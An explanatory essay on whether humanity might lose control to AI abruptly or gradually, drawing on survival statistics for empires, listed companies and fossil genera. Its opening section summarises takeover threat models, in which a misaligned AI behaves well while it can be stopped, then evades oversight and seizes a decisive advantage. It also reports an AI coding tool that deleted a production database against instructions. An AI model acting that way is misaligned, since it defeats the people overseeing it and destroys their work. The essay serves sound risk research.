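# Abrupt or gradual loss of human control to AI: what the decline of states, species and firms can tell us

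## Losing control slowly or suddenly: the question and the terms

In research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control is the possibility that people will become unable to direct the AI systems they have built, or the societies those systems help to run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. Some experts consider this implausible, while others take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction. Some researchers expect AI systems to seize control quickly, and others expect people to hand over influence gradually, perhaps over decades. Both sides appeal to history, so it matters how states, species and dominant firms have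 ended.

In the first picture, an abrupt takeover, a very capable AI system ends up with goals that conflict with what its developers intended. It behaves well while people can still stop it. Then its abilities jump, or many such systems act together, and it gains an advantage that no government or company can match. To do this, a system would need to evade oversight, carry out long plans and block countermeasures. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" hypothesis, because a single large event either kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Jedlička (2026), who criticizes the gradual accounts in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the writers who describe catastrophe this way.

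The other picture is gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many small replacements of people by AI, with no coordinated seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and workers spend them on what they want. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge lose out to firms that do not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to respond to its citizens. Companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to shape laws and opinion, which weakens people's means of slowing the process. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, though they may have been getting richer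 for a long time.

Some accounts do not fit neatly on either side. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a slow catastrophe ("going out with a whimper") and sudden breakdowns ("going out with a bang") as two parts of one story. In Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" alternative to the decisive hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken institutions for years until a modest shock causes a collapse. Whether that is gradual or abrupt depends on what one is timing, so the terms need definitions.

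### What it means to have control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much of the literature on losing control does not first define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably attain them. The goals must not be certain to come about anyway, so wanting the sun to rise does not count as controlling the sunrise. A person, a company, a government or even a loose group such as a research community can have control in this sense.

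Control of this kind has four requirements. A king, for example, must be able to choose his aims and drop the ones that fail. He needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, which for him means reports from the provinces, a council, and officials who carry out orders. He needs enough capacity, chiefly money and soldiers, to deal with whatever disturbs his plans. Chin and colleagues call this capacity "requisite variety", a term from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. Finally, the people who work for him must have aims that fit well enough with his own. Control can fail if any one of these requirements isn't met, as when a king has loyal ministers but an empty treasury.

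We therefore can't answer the question "was control lost?" without saying who lost it and over what. In Chin and colleagues' example of the *Titanic*, the captain could no longer save the ship once the iceberg had opened five compartments, but some passengers still achieved what they cared about most, reaching America alive. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence may become unable to establish the facts of a case, even though no AI has replaced the judge.

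Loss of control is the state in which a person, a group or humanity can no longer set or correct the course of what it nominally governs. Formal control is the title or legal right to decide outcomes, effective control is the power actually to decide them, and it is possible to have the first without the second. A constitutional monarch, for example, signs laws that a parliament has already settled. Chin and colleagues describe military command systems that formally keep a human "in the loop" while the humans, short of time, defer to what the AI recommends. They also recount how Starbucks in South Korea ran a promotion in May 2026 with a slogan, reportedly generated by an AI tool, that many people read as mocking the victims of a 1980 massacre. Seven employees took part in a four-stage approval process and had the right to stop the campaign, but in practice they were not deciding anything,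 and some reportedly signed off without opening the attachments.

Definitions differ on whether a loss of control has to be lasting. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the two definitions that came out of the broadest consultations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. By that definition, it already happened when an AI coding tool wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions. The incident doesn't count under the Safety Report's definition, because the people involved easily regained control. The simplest solution is to treat the loss and its permanence as separate facts with separate dates, since governments, too, can lose control and regain it.

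### Four moments in a decline

A complete decline has four moments worth dating separately. Weakening begins when the capacity to govern starts to shrink. The point of no return is the moment after which nothing those in charge could still do would restore their control. Effective control ends when somebody or something else decides outcomes. The formal end comes when those in charge also lose their title.

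The point of no return can come before the loss of effective control. A ruler can still be giving orders that people obey when no order he could give would save him. The forecaster Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that, for anyone trying to prevent an AI takeover, the date that matters is when they lose the ability to change where things are heading, which may come years before any AI system visibly holds power. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still safely confined, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe, and rival developers will release their own before anyone can talk them out of it. In another, much weaker AI systems are spread through the economy and earn so much money that the political opposition to slowing down is too strong. Christiano described a similar case on the podcast AXRP (2021), in which people have delegated their work to the equivalent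 of 100 billion AI employees, and the resulting system is far stronger than they are and could stop them from undoing the change.

The order is not fixed. A king who falls ill may lose effective control to a regent for a year and then take it back, without ever passing the point of no return. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI. Dependence on machines or a temporary interruption of human control is not permanent disempowerment, which requires that people have no realistic way left to restore their influence. Stix and colleagues describe a separate condition, a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. They think a society might stay in that state indefinitely without losing control.

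Whether a loss of control looks gradual or abrupt depends on which dates are chosen, as an invented example shows. A kingdom's revenue starts to fall in year 0 because the great landowners have found ways to avoid tax. At first the crown can still reverse the decline. By year 40 it has sold so many offices and pledged so much future income that no reform could save it. By year 55 the chief minister, who controls what money is left, decides everything, and the king signs what he is given. In year 90 a general deposes the dynasty in a day.

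Suppose the kingdom's court needs 20 years to notice a serious problem and start responding. If a fall is "gradual" when it takes longer than that and "abrupt" when it takes less, the kingdom's history fits both descriptions.

| Stretch of time | Length | For a court that needs 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening begins to point of no return (years 0 to 40) | 40 years | Gradual |
| Point of no return to loss of effective control (years 40 to 55) | 15 years | Abrupt |
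| Loss of effective control to formal end (years 55 to 90) | 35 years | Gradual |
| Weakening begins to formal end (years 0 to 90) | 90 years | Gradual |
| The deposition itself (year 90) | 1 day | Abrupt |

Suppose a kingdom falls in a palace coup, 50 years after it could last have been saved and 35 years after its king stopped deciding anything. A chronicler of the coup will call the fall sudden, and a historian of taxation will call it a long decay, though they agree on every fact. The coup is the most dramatic date but the least useful one, because by then the kingdom was long past saving. Much of the argument over whether humanity would lose control to AI slowly or suddenly could go wrong in the same way, with one side timing the erosion of control and the other the final takeover.

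A visible indicator may not track the point of no return. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* warns against using world economic growth to date the arrival of dangerous AI, because the point of no return could come years before or after growth accelerates. Kokotajlo also allows that influence may be lost over several years, and that the loss may already have begun.

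### Fast or slow compared with what

Whether a loss of control counts as fast depends on how often the overseer checks for it, so a number of years means little by itself. Surveys of the field usually measure speed in clock time. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), for instance, describes a range from instantaneous loss to loss over years. Chin and colleagues imagine a thermostat that measures a room's temperature once a year and so misses the arrival of winter, even though winter takes weeks to set in. They also describe a security guard who passes an entrance every three minutes and leaves it unwatched for two and a half of them. An intruder who needs two minutes at the door can get in, but one who needs ten will probably be caught.

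The kingdom's fate likewise depends on whether the court can notice the fall in revenue and start a remedy before year 40. If the court takes *n* years to notice and *r* more to agree on a response and begin it, the dynasty has a chance when *n* + *r* is less than 40. With twelve years to notice and eight to respond, the court acts in year 20, two decades before the decline becomes irreversible. But if the treasurer covers the shortfall with loans, so that the accounts look healthy until year 35, and the landowners in the council then hold up every reform for ten years, the court acts in year 45, which is too late. Revenue falls at the same rate in both cases, but the second decline is in effect abrupt for the people living through it, because it becomes irreversible before the court acts.

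So a slow loss of control is reassuring only if people can notice it and act on it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the concern that human control of armed forces might shrink in steps too small for anyone to detect before people have given up their authority. Acting early is also difficult because of what the Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on thin evidence may choose measures that fail or do harm, but waiting for more may leave society exposed. In year 10, a reformer at court could have pointed only to a few poor tax returns, which the landowners could have blamed on the weather.

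### Forecasting something that has never happened

Humanity has never lost control to AI, so nobody can count how often it happens or measure how long it takes. The fact that it hasn't happened yet is weak evidence about whether it will, because the systems in question are new. An insurer faces the same problem with a newly built house, which has no fire history, and so looks at the record of other houses of similar size and materials. Those houses are a reference class, a set of past cases judged similar enough to a new case to serve as a basis for forecasting it.

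Forecasters use a reference class to get a starting estimate from past cases, which they can then adjust for whatever is different about the new one. Without a reference class, they would have to reason from the mechanism alone, setting out each step by which AI systems might gain power, guessing how likely it is, and combining the guesses. Their story might be right, but they couldn't check their numbers against past outcomes. For loss of control, the candidate classes include states, species and firms. These could supply a rate, meaning how often such things end in a given period, and a shape, meaning how the four moments tend to be spaced. Choosing a class is one of the hard parts, because a single case can fit several classes that might give quite different answers. The invented kingdom, for example, could go into a class of states, a class of ruling families, or a class of masters whose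 servants took over.

Dating the point of no return requires a comparison of this sort. A chronicle can give the day of the coup, and account books can show roughly when revenue began to fall, but no document records when reform could no longer have worked, because that depends on what would have happened if the court had tried it. The best evidence is what happened to similar kingdoms that did try reform, some earlier in their decline and some later.

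## How long states, species and firms last

Researchers have worked out how long empires, listed companies and groups of fossil animals usually last, using methods borrowed from the study of human mortality. Their results bear on two opposite intuitions about any long-standing arrangement, including human control over human affairs. Some people feel that it must be due to end, and others that it has proved too sturdy to fail.

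### Survival curves and hazard rates

A survival curve shows the share of a group that still exists at each age. The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance that something that still exists will end in the next unit of time, such as a year. For people, the hazard rate is much higher at 100 than at 85. More people die at 85 only because so few reach 100.

The hazard can rise with age, as it does for adults, or fall, as it does for small children. The simplest case is a hazard that never changes. Take 1,000 kingdoms with a hazard of 1% a year. About ten end in the first year, and by the time only 500 are left, about five end each year. The share that survives to age *t* is then

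*S*(*t*) = exp(−*ht*)

Statisticians call this an exponential distribution. The mean lifespan is 1/*h*, and the half-life, the time it takes for half the group to disappear, is about 0.69/*h*.

Suppose empires last 220 years on average. Their hazard is 1/220, or about 0.45% a year, and the chance that an empire ends within the next 50 years is 1 − exp(−50/220), or 20%. Companies with a half-life of ten years have a hazard of 0.69/10, or about 6.9% a year, and 97% of them would disappear over 50 years.

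If the hazard is constant, an empire's age doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. An empire in its 5th year and one in its 500th both have a 20% chance of ending within 50 years, and both would last another 220 years on average. Lifespans would also vary widely by chance, even if all empires were equally strong. With a mean of 220 years, one empire in twenty would end within about 11 years and one in twenty would last more than 650.

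To see whether a hazard is constant, researchers plot the survival curve with a logarithmic vertical axis. A constant hazard gives a straight line. If the line gets steeper, the hazard is rising with age, and if it flattens, the hazard is falling.

### States and empires

In 2011, the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman found that the lifespans of 41 empires fitted an exponential curve with a mean of 220 years well. He used start and end dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera had compiled for empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. If empires with that mean lifespan had the same chance of ending each year, whatever their age, about 15 of the 41 should have ended within a century and about 7 should have reached four centuries. On the full list, published in Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, 18 lasted a century or less and 6 lasted four centuries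 or more. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found the same exponential shape in a larger set of 168 empires.

But forty-one cases is a small sample, and it might well not have shown even a doubling of the hazard between an empire's first century and its third.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) reached a different result with a sample eight times as large. It applied survival analysis to 324 premodern states from the MOROS ("mortality of states") database and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation, then levelled off. Scheffer and colleagues take this as evidence that as states age, they lose resilience, the ability to return to their previous condition after a shock.

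A state's risk of ending eventually stops rising, so a few states last far longer than the rest. A person's risk of dying keeps doubling, roughly every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, so very few people live past 100.

The researchers ran the same analysis on 291 polities from Seshat, a databank of historical societies, and got a similar result. Luke Kemp, a co-author who led the work on MOROS, adds in *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (BBC, 2025) that the pattern remained when they left out dynasties. Dynasties tend to be short-lived because families die out or fight over the succession.

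The study used 324 premodern states and appears to cover 2000 BCE to 1800 CE, though accounts of it disagree about the period. Washington State University gives it as five millennia. The BBC article gives it as 3,000 years, but the dates it lists, 2000 BCE to 1800 CE, span 3,800. These accounts probably confuse the study with the whole MOROS database. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) reports that the database contains over 440 states and runs from 3100 BCE to 2021.

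Kemp compiled MOROS partly from Seshat, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. He also left out 30 polities because he couldn't tell whether they were states or because their dates were too uncertain. These included Elam, in what is now Iran, which at ten centuries is the longest-lived empire on Arbesman's list, and Venice, which lasted over a thousand years. Leaving out such cases makes old states look more fragile than they were. But a state that fell within a few years may have left too little trace to get into any database, which would make young states look safer than they were.

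The "end" of a state in MOROS can mean the collapse of a whole society, a change in the form of government, such as Rome's from republic to empire, or a coup in which one Chinese dynasty replaced another. In such a coup, the ruling family lost control of the state, but the state may have gone on governing much as before.

Other researchers have found different patterns, depending on what they counted. Harper's *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* reports that the hazard rises with age for civilizations between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE, but *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* reports a constant hazard. *Cliophysics* finds that the risk of political change in many modern African countries is high at first, then low, then high again.

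Results for China depend heavily on the choice of unit. One study that Kemp cites fitted a power law to the lifespans of 22 Chinese dynasties, which would mean that a dynasty's risk of ending falls as it ages. But Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, points out that dynasties of the past two thousand years rarely lasted more than about 300 years, which suggests that the risk rises. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood found that the reigns of individual emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years.

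The studies agree more closely on how long states last on average than on how age affects their risk of ending. Besides Arbesman's 220 years, the BBC article mentions an average of about 201 years in a database of historical crises, and Open Forum's *Goliath's curse* reports 326 years from a later book by Kemp. If the risk were constant, these averages would imply that a state has a 0.3% to 0.5% chance of ending each year, or 14% to 22% over 50 years. That range is a usable starting estimate, but it is much less certain whether a particular state's age should raise or lower it.

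### Companies

Researchers had reasons to expect a firm's age to affect its risk of failure in several ways. New firms lack experience and business contacts, so they might be the most likely to fail. But new firms can also draw on their founders' money, so the risk might peak a few years later, when that money runs out. Old firms might instead be at most risk, because they accumulate rules and habits or because they have specialized in something customers no longer want.

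In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues tested these ideas on more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when its sales reports first appeared in a commercial database and as dead when the reports stopped.

The first estimate used only firms that had both entered and left the market during those years. It gave a hazard of about 9.9% a year and a half-life of about seven years. But this estimate is biased because it leaves out the 6,873 companies that outlived the study. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that the researcher knows the company reached a certain age but not how old it will be when it ends.

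To include these companies, the authors divided the number of deaths by the total years that all the companies had lived during the study. A company still trading adds years to the total without adding a death. This gave a hazard of 5.8% a year, or a half-life of about 12 years. They also used methods that don't assume a constant hazard, and an exponential curve still fitted well. Overall, they put the typical half-life at about ten years in every business sector.

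Fewer companies disappeared in their first few years than a constant hazard would imply, and more may survive to a very old age. The database also contains suspiciously few deaths before 1975. Repeating the analysis without those years gave a hazard of 5.1%.

Most of the deaths behind this ten-year half-life were not business failures. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of them, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. If those shares are the same at every age, a company's total hazard of 6.9% a year includes only about 0.55% a year from bankruptcy and liquidation. That is close to the figure for empires, though the database's large "other" category may include more failures. After a takeover, the old managers answer to a new owner, so they have lost control in one sense, but the staff, factories and products may all remain.

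Richmond and Roehner (2022) disagree that age makes no difference. In *On the Mortality of Companies*, they argue that the hazard falls for the first 20 to 30 years of a company's life and then rises, as it does for people. The evidence for the fall is good, as it comes from groups of American start-ups that each include over 500,000 companies. The fall needn't conflict with Daepp and colleagues' results, since most start-ups never reach the stock market.

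The evidence for the later rise is much weaker. It comes from 53 companies that were in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London stock market, in 1984 but not in 2021. Their dates of birth and death come from Wikipedia. Because every company in the sample is dead, the measured hazard must rise as the last ones disappear, even if age has no effect on a company's risk of dying. Daepp and colleagues included surviving companies to avoid this kind of error.

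### Species

The idea that age might not matter draws heavily on biology. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen plotted survival curves for many groups of fossil animals, which were often close to straight lines. He proposed a law of constant extinction, which states that a group's chance of dying out in the next interval does not depend on how long it has existed, if ecological conditions are similar.

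Van Valen explained this with the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay where she is. Each species adapts, but so do its competitors, so none gets permanently ahead. *Do species age?* compares species to runners on a moving walkway going the wrong way, who can fall off at any moment, however long they have been running.

The law has held up well for mammals. Earlier tests looked at families and genera (a genus is a group of closely related species). In *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, Žliobaitė (2024) tested individual species and found nearly straight lines in all six of the largest orders of fossil mammals, including rodents, carnivores and primates. Hominins, the group that includes humans, may be an exception. Their risk of extinction seems to have risen with the age of the species, but there are few hominin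 species, and researchers may have divided the fossils into too many.

Extinction risk may be unrelated to age only in quiet times. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* (Jouault, Nel and colleagues, 2022) covers insect genera before, during and after the mass extinction of about 252 million years ago, which wiped out 83% of them. The researchers found no effect of age in the calm periods, although their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a considerable one. During the crisis, older genera were much more likely to die out. The researchers suggest that these genera had adapted to forests that were then disappearing.

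In the sea, however, older genera have usually survived better than younger ones, even among genera that were equally widespread and had similar numbers of species. For some groups, the findings conflict. Jouault and colleagues cite studies in which young groups of planktonic foraminifera, single-celled organisms with shells, were at greater risk than old ones, but at least one other study found the reverse. They also cite evidence that young groups of carnivores were more vulnerable, whereas Žliobaitė finds that age made no difference.

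### Survivorship bias

The hazard of a group can fall with age even if none of its members ever changes, because the fragile ones disappear early and those that remain are mostly sturdy. Because of this survivorship bias, the better survival of older genera doesn't by itself show that a genus gets stronger with age, perhaps by spreading or adapting. *Theories and Models* describes a similar idea about human creations, popularized by the writer Nassim Taleb, that the longer something like a civilization has lasted, the longer we should expect it to go on. Survivorship bias could produce that pattern too, even if no civilization gets stronger with age.

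A group of companies might contain 1,000 fragile ones, each with a 20% chance of failing each year, and 1,000 sturdy ones, each with a 2% chance. Each company's chance of failing stays the same over time. Someone who cannot tell the two kinds apart will see only the group's average failure rate.

| Year | Fragile companies left | Sturdy companies left | Average hazard (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
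| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11% |
| 5 | 368 | 905 | 7% |
| 10 | 135 | 819 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 18 | 670 | 2.5% |

In ten years the average hazard falls from 11% to about 4.5%, but a fragile company that survives that long still has a hazard of 20% a year. An observer who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that companies learn from experience, and even advise a fragile company to hold on until it is ten years old. Demographers face the same problem in human populations, where, as *Frailty or resilience?* explains, hidden differences between people distort measured death rates.

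In a July 2026 preprint, *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues asked whether survivorship bias alone could explain the pattern in the sea. They used the paleontologist Jack Sepkoski's catalogue of marine fossils, which divides the past into intervals and records when each genus appeared and disappeared. They treated each boundary between intervals as an extinction event and drew 84 curves. Each curve shows what share of the genera alive just before an event survived it, depending on how long ago they had originated.

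The curves generally show older genera surviving better. They also contain sudden jumps, many of which coincide with earlier mass extinctions. A genus that survived one mass extinction is more likely to survive the next than a genus that appeared afterwards, by more than their difference in age would explain. This makes sense if the earlier extinction had removed the more vulnerable genera.

The authors then built a model that generates artificial fossil records. Each genus gets a random level of "toughness" when it originates, and that level never changes. In each interval, the model creates as many new genera as the real catalogue contains. At each extinction event, it removes as many genera as really died out, starting with the least tough. The model has no adjustable parameters, but it still explained 25% of the variation in survival.

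The model's main fault was that it made old genera too safe. In the model, a genus that had survived a severe event could never die out in a milder one. For example, 585 genera died out in an event about 256 million years ago. The model removed only genera that had originated within the previous 34 million years or so, but some of those that actually died out were older.

The revised model corrects this by adding luck. At each event, it multiplies the toughness of every genus by a random factor before removing the weakest, so a tough genus can die and a weak one can survive. A single number sets how much luck matters. If it is zero, toughness alone decides which genera die, as before. If it is very large, toughness hardly matters and every genus has the same risk, as in Van Valen's law.

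With the best value for that number, the model's predicted survival rates correlated with the real ones at 0.95 and were typically within about six percentage points of them. The model now explained 64% of the variation. In the artificial records, 57% of extinctions were due to bad luck, meaning the genus was tough enough to survive the event but drew an unfavorable factor.

The paper also tested directly for aging by letting toughness grow or shrink steadily over the life of a genus. This hardly improved the fit, and the best-fitting rate of change was close to zero. So the marine record gives no sign that genera generally get tougher with age. Some genera may still have done so, since the analysis covers only overall patterns.

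The 57% figure calls for some care because the model uses one number for toughness, which can't represent resistance to both an ice age and an asteroid impact. These threaten different kinds of animals, so some of what the model treats as luck is ordinary biology that it leaves out. The model fits a few events especially badly. Two fairly mild ones, about 282 and 245 million years ago, killed only 12% and 14% of genera, but unusually many of the genera they killed were very old. Surviving many past shocks is weaker evidence of safety when the next one is of a different kind.

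Survivorship bias also affects the results for states, because it pushes the average hazard down as a group gets older. Scheffer and colleagues found that the hazard nevertheless rises for the first two centuries, which is fairly good evidence that the states themselves were changing. The levelling off after that is harder to interpret. Old states may have stopped getting weaker, or each may have gone on weakening while the most fragile dropped out.

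### Why lifespans don't show how fast things end

All these studies record when something ended, but that date alone does not show how long the ending took. Kemp notes that the usual date for the collapse of the Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean, 1177 BCE, stands for a process that took decades. The end of the Byzantine Empire could be dated to 1453, when the Ottomans took Constantinople, to 1204, when crusaders sacked it, or even to the 7th century, when it lost a great deal of territory. Scheffer and colleagues dealt with such disputes by using both early and late dates, which helps measure lifespans but not the speed of a fall. In the marine fossil catalogue, a typical interval is nearly six million years long, so a genus could dwindle for a million years and still appear to vanish at a single boundary.

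A constant hazard can fit both sudden deaths and long declines. Consider two hypothetical groups of 41 empires. In the first, empires fall to invasions without warning, at a constant hazard and after 220 years on average. In the second, an irreversible decline begins at random, after 170 years on average, and ends the empire exactly 50 years later. The average lifespan is 220 years in both groups. The table shows the expected number of empires in each group that survive to a given age.

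| Age | Empires left, sudden invasions | Empires left, 50-year declines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 26 | 31 |
| 200 years | 17 | 17 |
| 400 years | 7 | 5 |

Differences of this size could easily be due to chance in samples this small, so we can't tell from Arbesman's data whether empires usually fell in a year or over half a century. Unlike the others, the declining empires can't end in their first 50 years, which makes them look safer when young. Part of the early rise in risk that Scheffer and colleagues found could therefore reflect the time a state takes to decline. To find out which kind of ending was more common, we would need to know what happened to an empire's territory, revenue or army in the years before it fell.

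## Whether they shrink before they end

Territory is easier to trace over many centuries than revenue or armies, because historical atlases show roughly which lands an empire held and when. Ciliberti tracked the size of the 168 empires whose lifespans he studied. Paleontologists have similarly measured how widespread a species or genus of fossil animals was from its first appearance to its last.

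### Empires

The 168 empires lasted a median of 210 years, but a few very long-lived ones raise the mean to 298. To measure size, Ciliberti counted how many of today's countries each empire covered at a given time. He then placed every empire on a common scale from its foundation to its end, so he could average one that lasted 50 years with one that lasted 1,000.

The average empire began at about two-thirds of its maximum size. It grew for the first 80% of its life and then shrank, but it still ended about as large as its lifetime average. Ciliberti puts the peak at about 250 years in one passage and about 100 in another, perhaps because the curve rises so little between those points.

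Empires that lasted less than about three centuries typically grew by half and then stayed at that size until they ended. Longer-lived empires shrank over roughly the last fifth of their lives, or about a century for an empire that lasted 500 years, but they too were still large when they fell. The curves for empires before and after 500 CE did not differ significantly.

Ciliberti concludes that a large empire usually ends because of a rare outside shock, such as an invasion or a climate crisis. He uses a simple equation in which an empire grows in proportion to its size until pressure from its neighbors holds it back. The equation fits the short-lived empires well without any shocks, so he infers that shocks come only once in several centuries. But the equation also leaves out civil wars, revolts and bankruptcies, so its fit doesn't show that the shocks that end large empires come from outside.

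Counting modern countries is a crude way to measure an empire's size. An empire could lose a vast area of what is now Russia without its count changing, but losing the former Yugoslavia would lower the count by at least six. Ciliberti compared his counts with earlier estimates of land area. They matched well for the Ottoman and Mongol empires, among others, and less well elsewhere. He found no consistent error in either direction and expects the errors to cancel out, but they may not for small empires. An empire that fitted inside one modern country would probably keep a count of one until it ended, however much land it had lost. If short-lived empires also tended to be small, that could partly explain why they don't appear to shrink.

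The result also depends on what counts as one empire. Ciliberti counts every Chinese dynasty separately. When a rebel general overthrew a dynasty and took over most of its territory, the data would show an empire that ended at full size. Since dynasties rarely lasted much longer than three centuries, most would belong to the short-lived group, where he found no contraction. The paper describes Rome and Byzantium as one long political entity in one passage but seems to list them as two empires in another. The loss of the western provinces in the 5th century is a contraction in the middle of the empire's life if the two are counted together, but comes close to being the end of the Roman Empire if they are counted separately.

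Ciliberti's test of whether an exponential curve fits the lifespans is also flawed. It gave a p-value of 0.71, and only a value below 0.05 would have counted against the curve. But the standard test assumes that the researcher chose the curve in advance, and Ciliberti took its mean, 298 years, from the data he was testing. That brings the curve closer to the data, so 0.71 is too high. A corrected test would probably still not rule out an exponential curve, and his findings about size don't depend on it.

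Even a perfect map of a state's territory would not show who controlled it. By Ciliberti's count, the Holy Roman Empire stayed about the same size throughout its existence, though in its last centuries the emperor had little power over the princes who ruled most of it.

### How an average can hide sudden losses

The small error bars on the average curve show only how precisely Ciliberti knows the average, though he takes them to mean that the average empire is a typical one. With 168 empires, they are about 13 times smaller than the usual spread between empires. His own examples vary a great deal. The Roman Empire began small, grew large and shrank slowly, a history nothing like the Holy Roman Empire's.

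An average curve can even have a shape that none of the individual curves has. For example, five empires might each rule ten provinces. At some point in the second half of its life, each empire loses eight provinces in a single war, then survives for a while with the other two. The table shows how many provinces each empire holds at different points in its life.

| Share of life completed | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
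|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 55% | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8.4 |
| 65% | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 75% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 85% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The average in Ciliberti's data falls steadily for half a lifetime. That could be because the long-lived empires shrank little by little, or because they lost territory in sudden steps at different times.

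Averaging preserves a sudden loss if it comes at the same point in every lifespan. If all five empires had lost their eight provinces just before the end, the average would have dropped as sharply as each empire did. So a smooth decline in an average is weak evidence that the individual declines were smooth, but a sharp drop at the end is hard to produce by averaging gradual declines.

### Fossil shellfish

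The best-known evidence that species shrink slowly before they die out comes from fossil shells in New Zealand. In *Rise and Fall of Species Occupancy in Cenozoic Fossil Mollusks*, Foote, Crampton and colleagues (2007) traced marine molluscs, such as snails and clams, over roughly the last 66 million years. They measured occupancy, the share of sampled places where a species or genus is found. According to *King for a Day*, a conference abstract on the same fossils, they also counted the map sheets on which each mollusc occurred and measured the greatest distance between its fossils.

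Both species and genera spread slowly, reached a brief peak around the middle of their existence and then declined slowly. The researchers found no general tendency for established species to stay near their peak until something removed them. They concluded that the species at greatest risk of extinction are those that have already been declining for a long time. Foote's *Symmetric waxing and waning of marine invertebrate genera*, from the same year, found that a much wider range of marine genera also rose and fell symmetrically on average.

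These curves are also averages, and averaging can make a rise and fall look more symmetrical than it usually is. *Enforced symmetry* (Hohmann and Jarochowska, 2019) showed this with fossils of foraminifera. It scored the history of each species from 0, for a rise and fall that mirror each other exactly, to 1, for complete asymmetry. The species scored 0.59 on average, but the single curve made by averaging their histories scored 0.036. Only 4% of the species were more symmetrical than that curve.

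A second problem is that a study of extinct species includes only histories that end at zero. Hohmann and Jarochowska give the example of a quantity that has a 60% chance of going up by one at each step and a 40% chance of going down by one. Most such quantities keep growing. But those that start at zero and return to it after exactly 20 steps must have gone up ten times and down ten times. Any such path is as likely as its mirror image, so their average is a symmetrical rise and fall that doesn't show the quantity's tendency to grow.

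Pigot, Owens and Orme (2012), in *Speciation and Extinction Drive the Appearance of Directional Range Size Evolution*, applied a similar idea to 140 of the New Zealand species. They confirmed that a majority, about 57%, were most widespread in the middle third of their existence. They then simulated species whose ranges grew or shrank at random. Under some assumptions, the simulation produced about the same mix of histories as the real molluscs. New species that happened to shrink at once disappeared too quickly to enter the analysis, so the remaining species seemed to tend to spread. Every species in the sample was extinct, so each had to shrink eventually. The data are also coarse, as 44% of the species appear in only three time intervals, which is barely enough to show a rise and a fall.

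If the random account is right, the molluscs may still have declined before they died out, but the decline did not mean that they were bound to. A species that had lost half its range would have been about as likely to expand next as to shrink further. Its history looks like a long decline only because we know it ended in extinction. The point of no return could therefore have come very late in the decline.

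### Correcting the fossil record

Fossil collecting can make a genus look rarer at the start and end of its existence than it was. *Sampling Biases in the Rise and Fall of Fossil Marine Animal Genera* (Chupongstimun, 2023) described two ways this happens, and a similar but fuller later analysis added a third.

The first bias arises because a genus's first and last intervals are defined as the earliest and latest in which collectors found it. They may miss it in the intervals between, and it then drops out of the average. Suppose a rare genus lives at two of 50 sampled sites throughout five intervals, but collectors find it only in the first, third and fifth. Its low occupancy pulls down the average in the first and last intervals, while in the second and fourth the average covers only more common genera. In a simulation of 100,000 groups of animals whose true occupancy never changed, this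 bias alone produced an apparent jump after they originated and an apparent drop before they died out. The remedy is to count a genus in its first interval only if it also appears in the second, and in its last only if it also appears in the one before.

The second bias arises because genera rarely appear or die out exactly at the boundary of an interval. If a genus died out a third of the way through its last interval, it had less time to leave fossils there, so it looks rarer than it was. Similarly, a shop that closes in April has low sales for the year even if it was as busy as ever. To correct for this, the researchers divide each interval into shorter parts and measure a genus only in the parts that it must have lived through completely. A genus found in the last part of an interval, for example, must have lived through the earlier parts.

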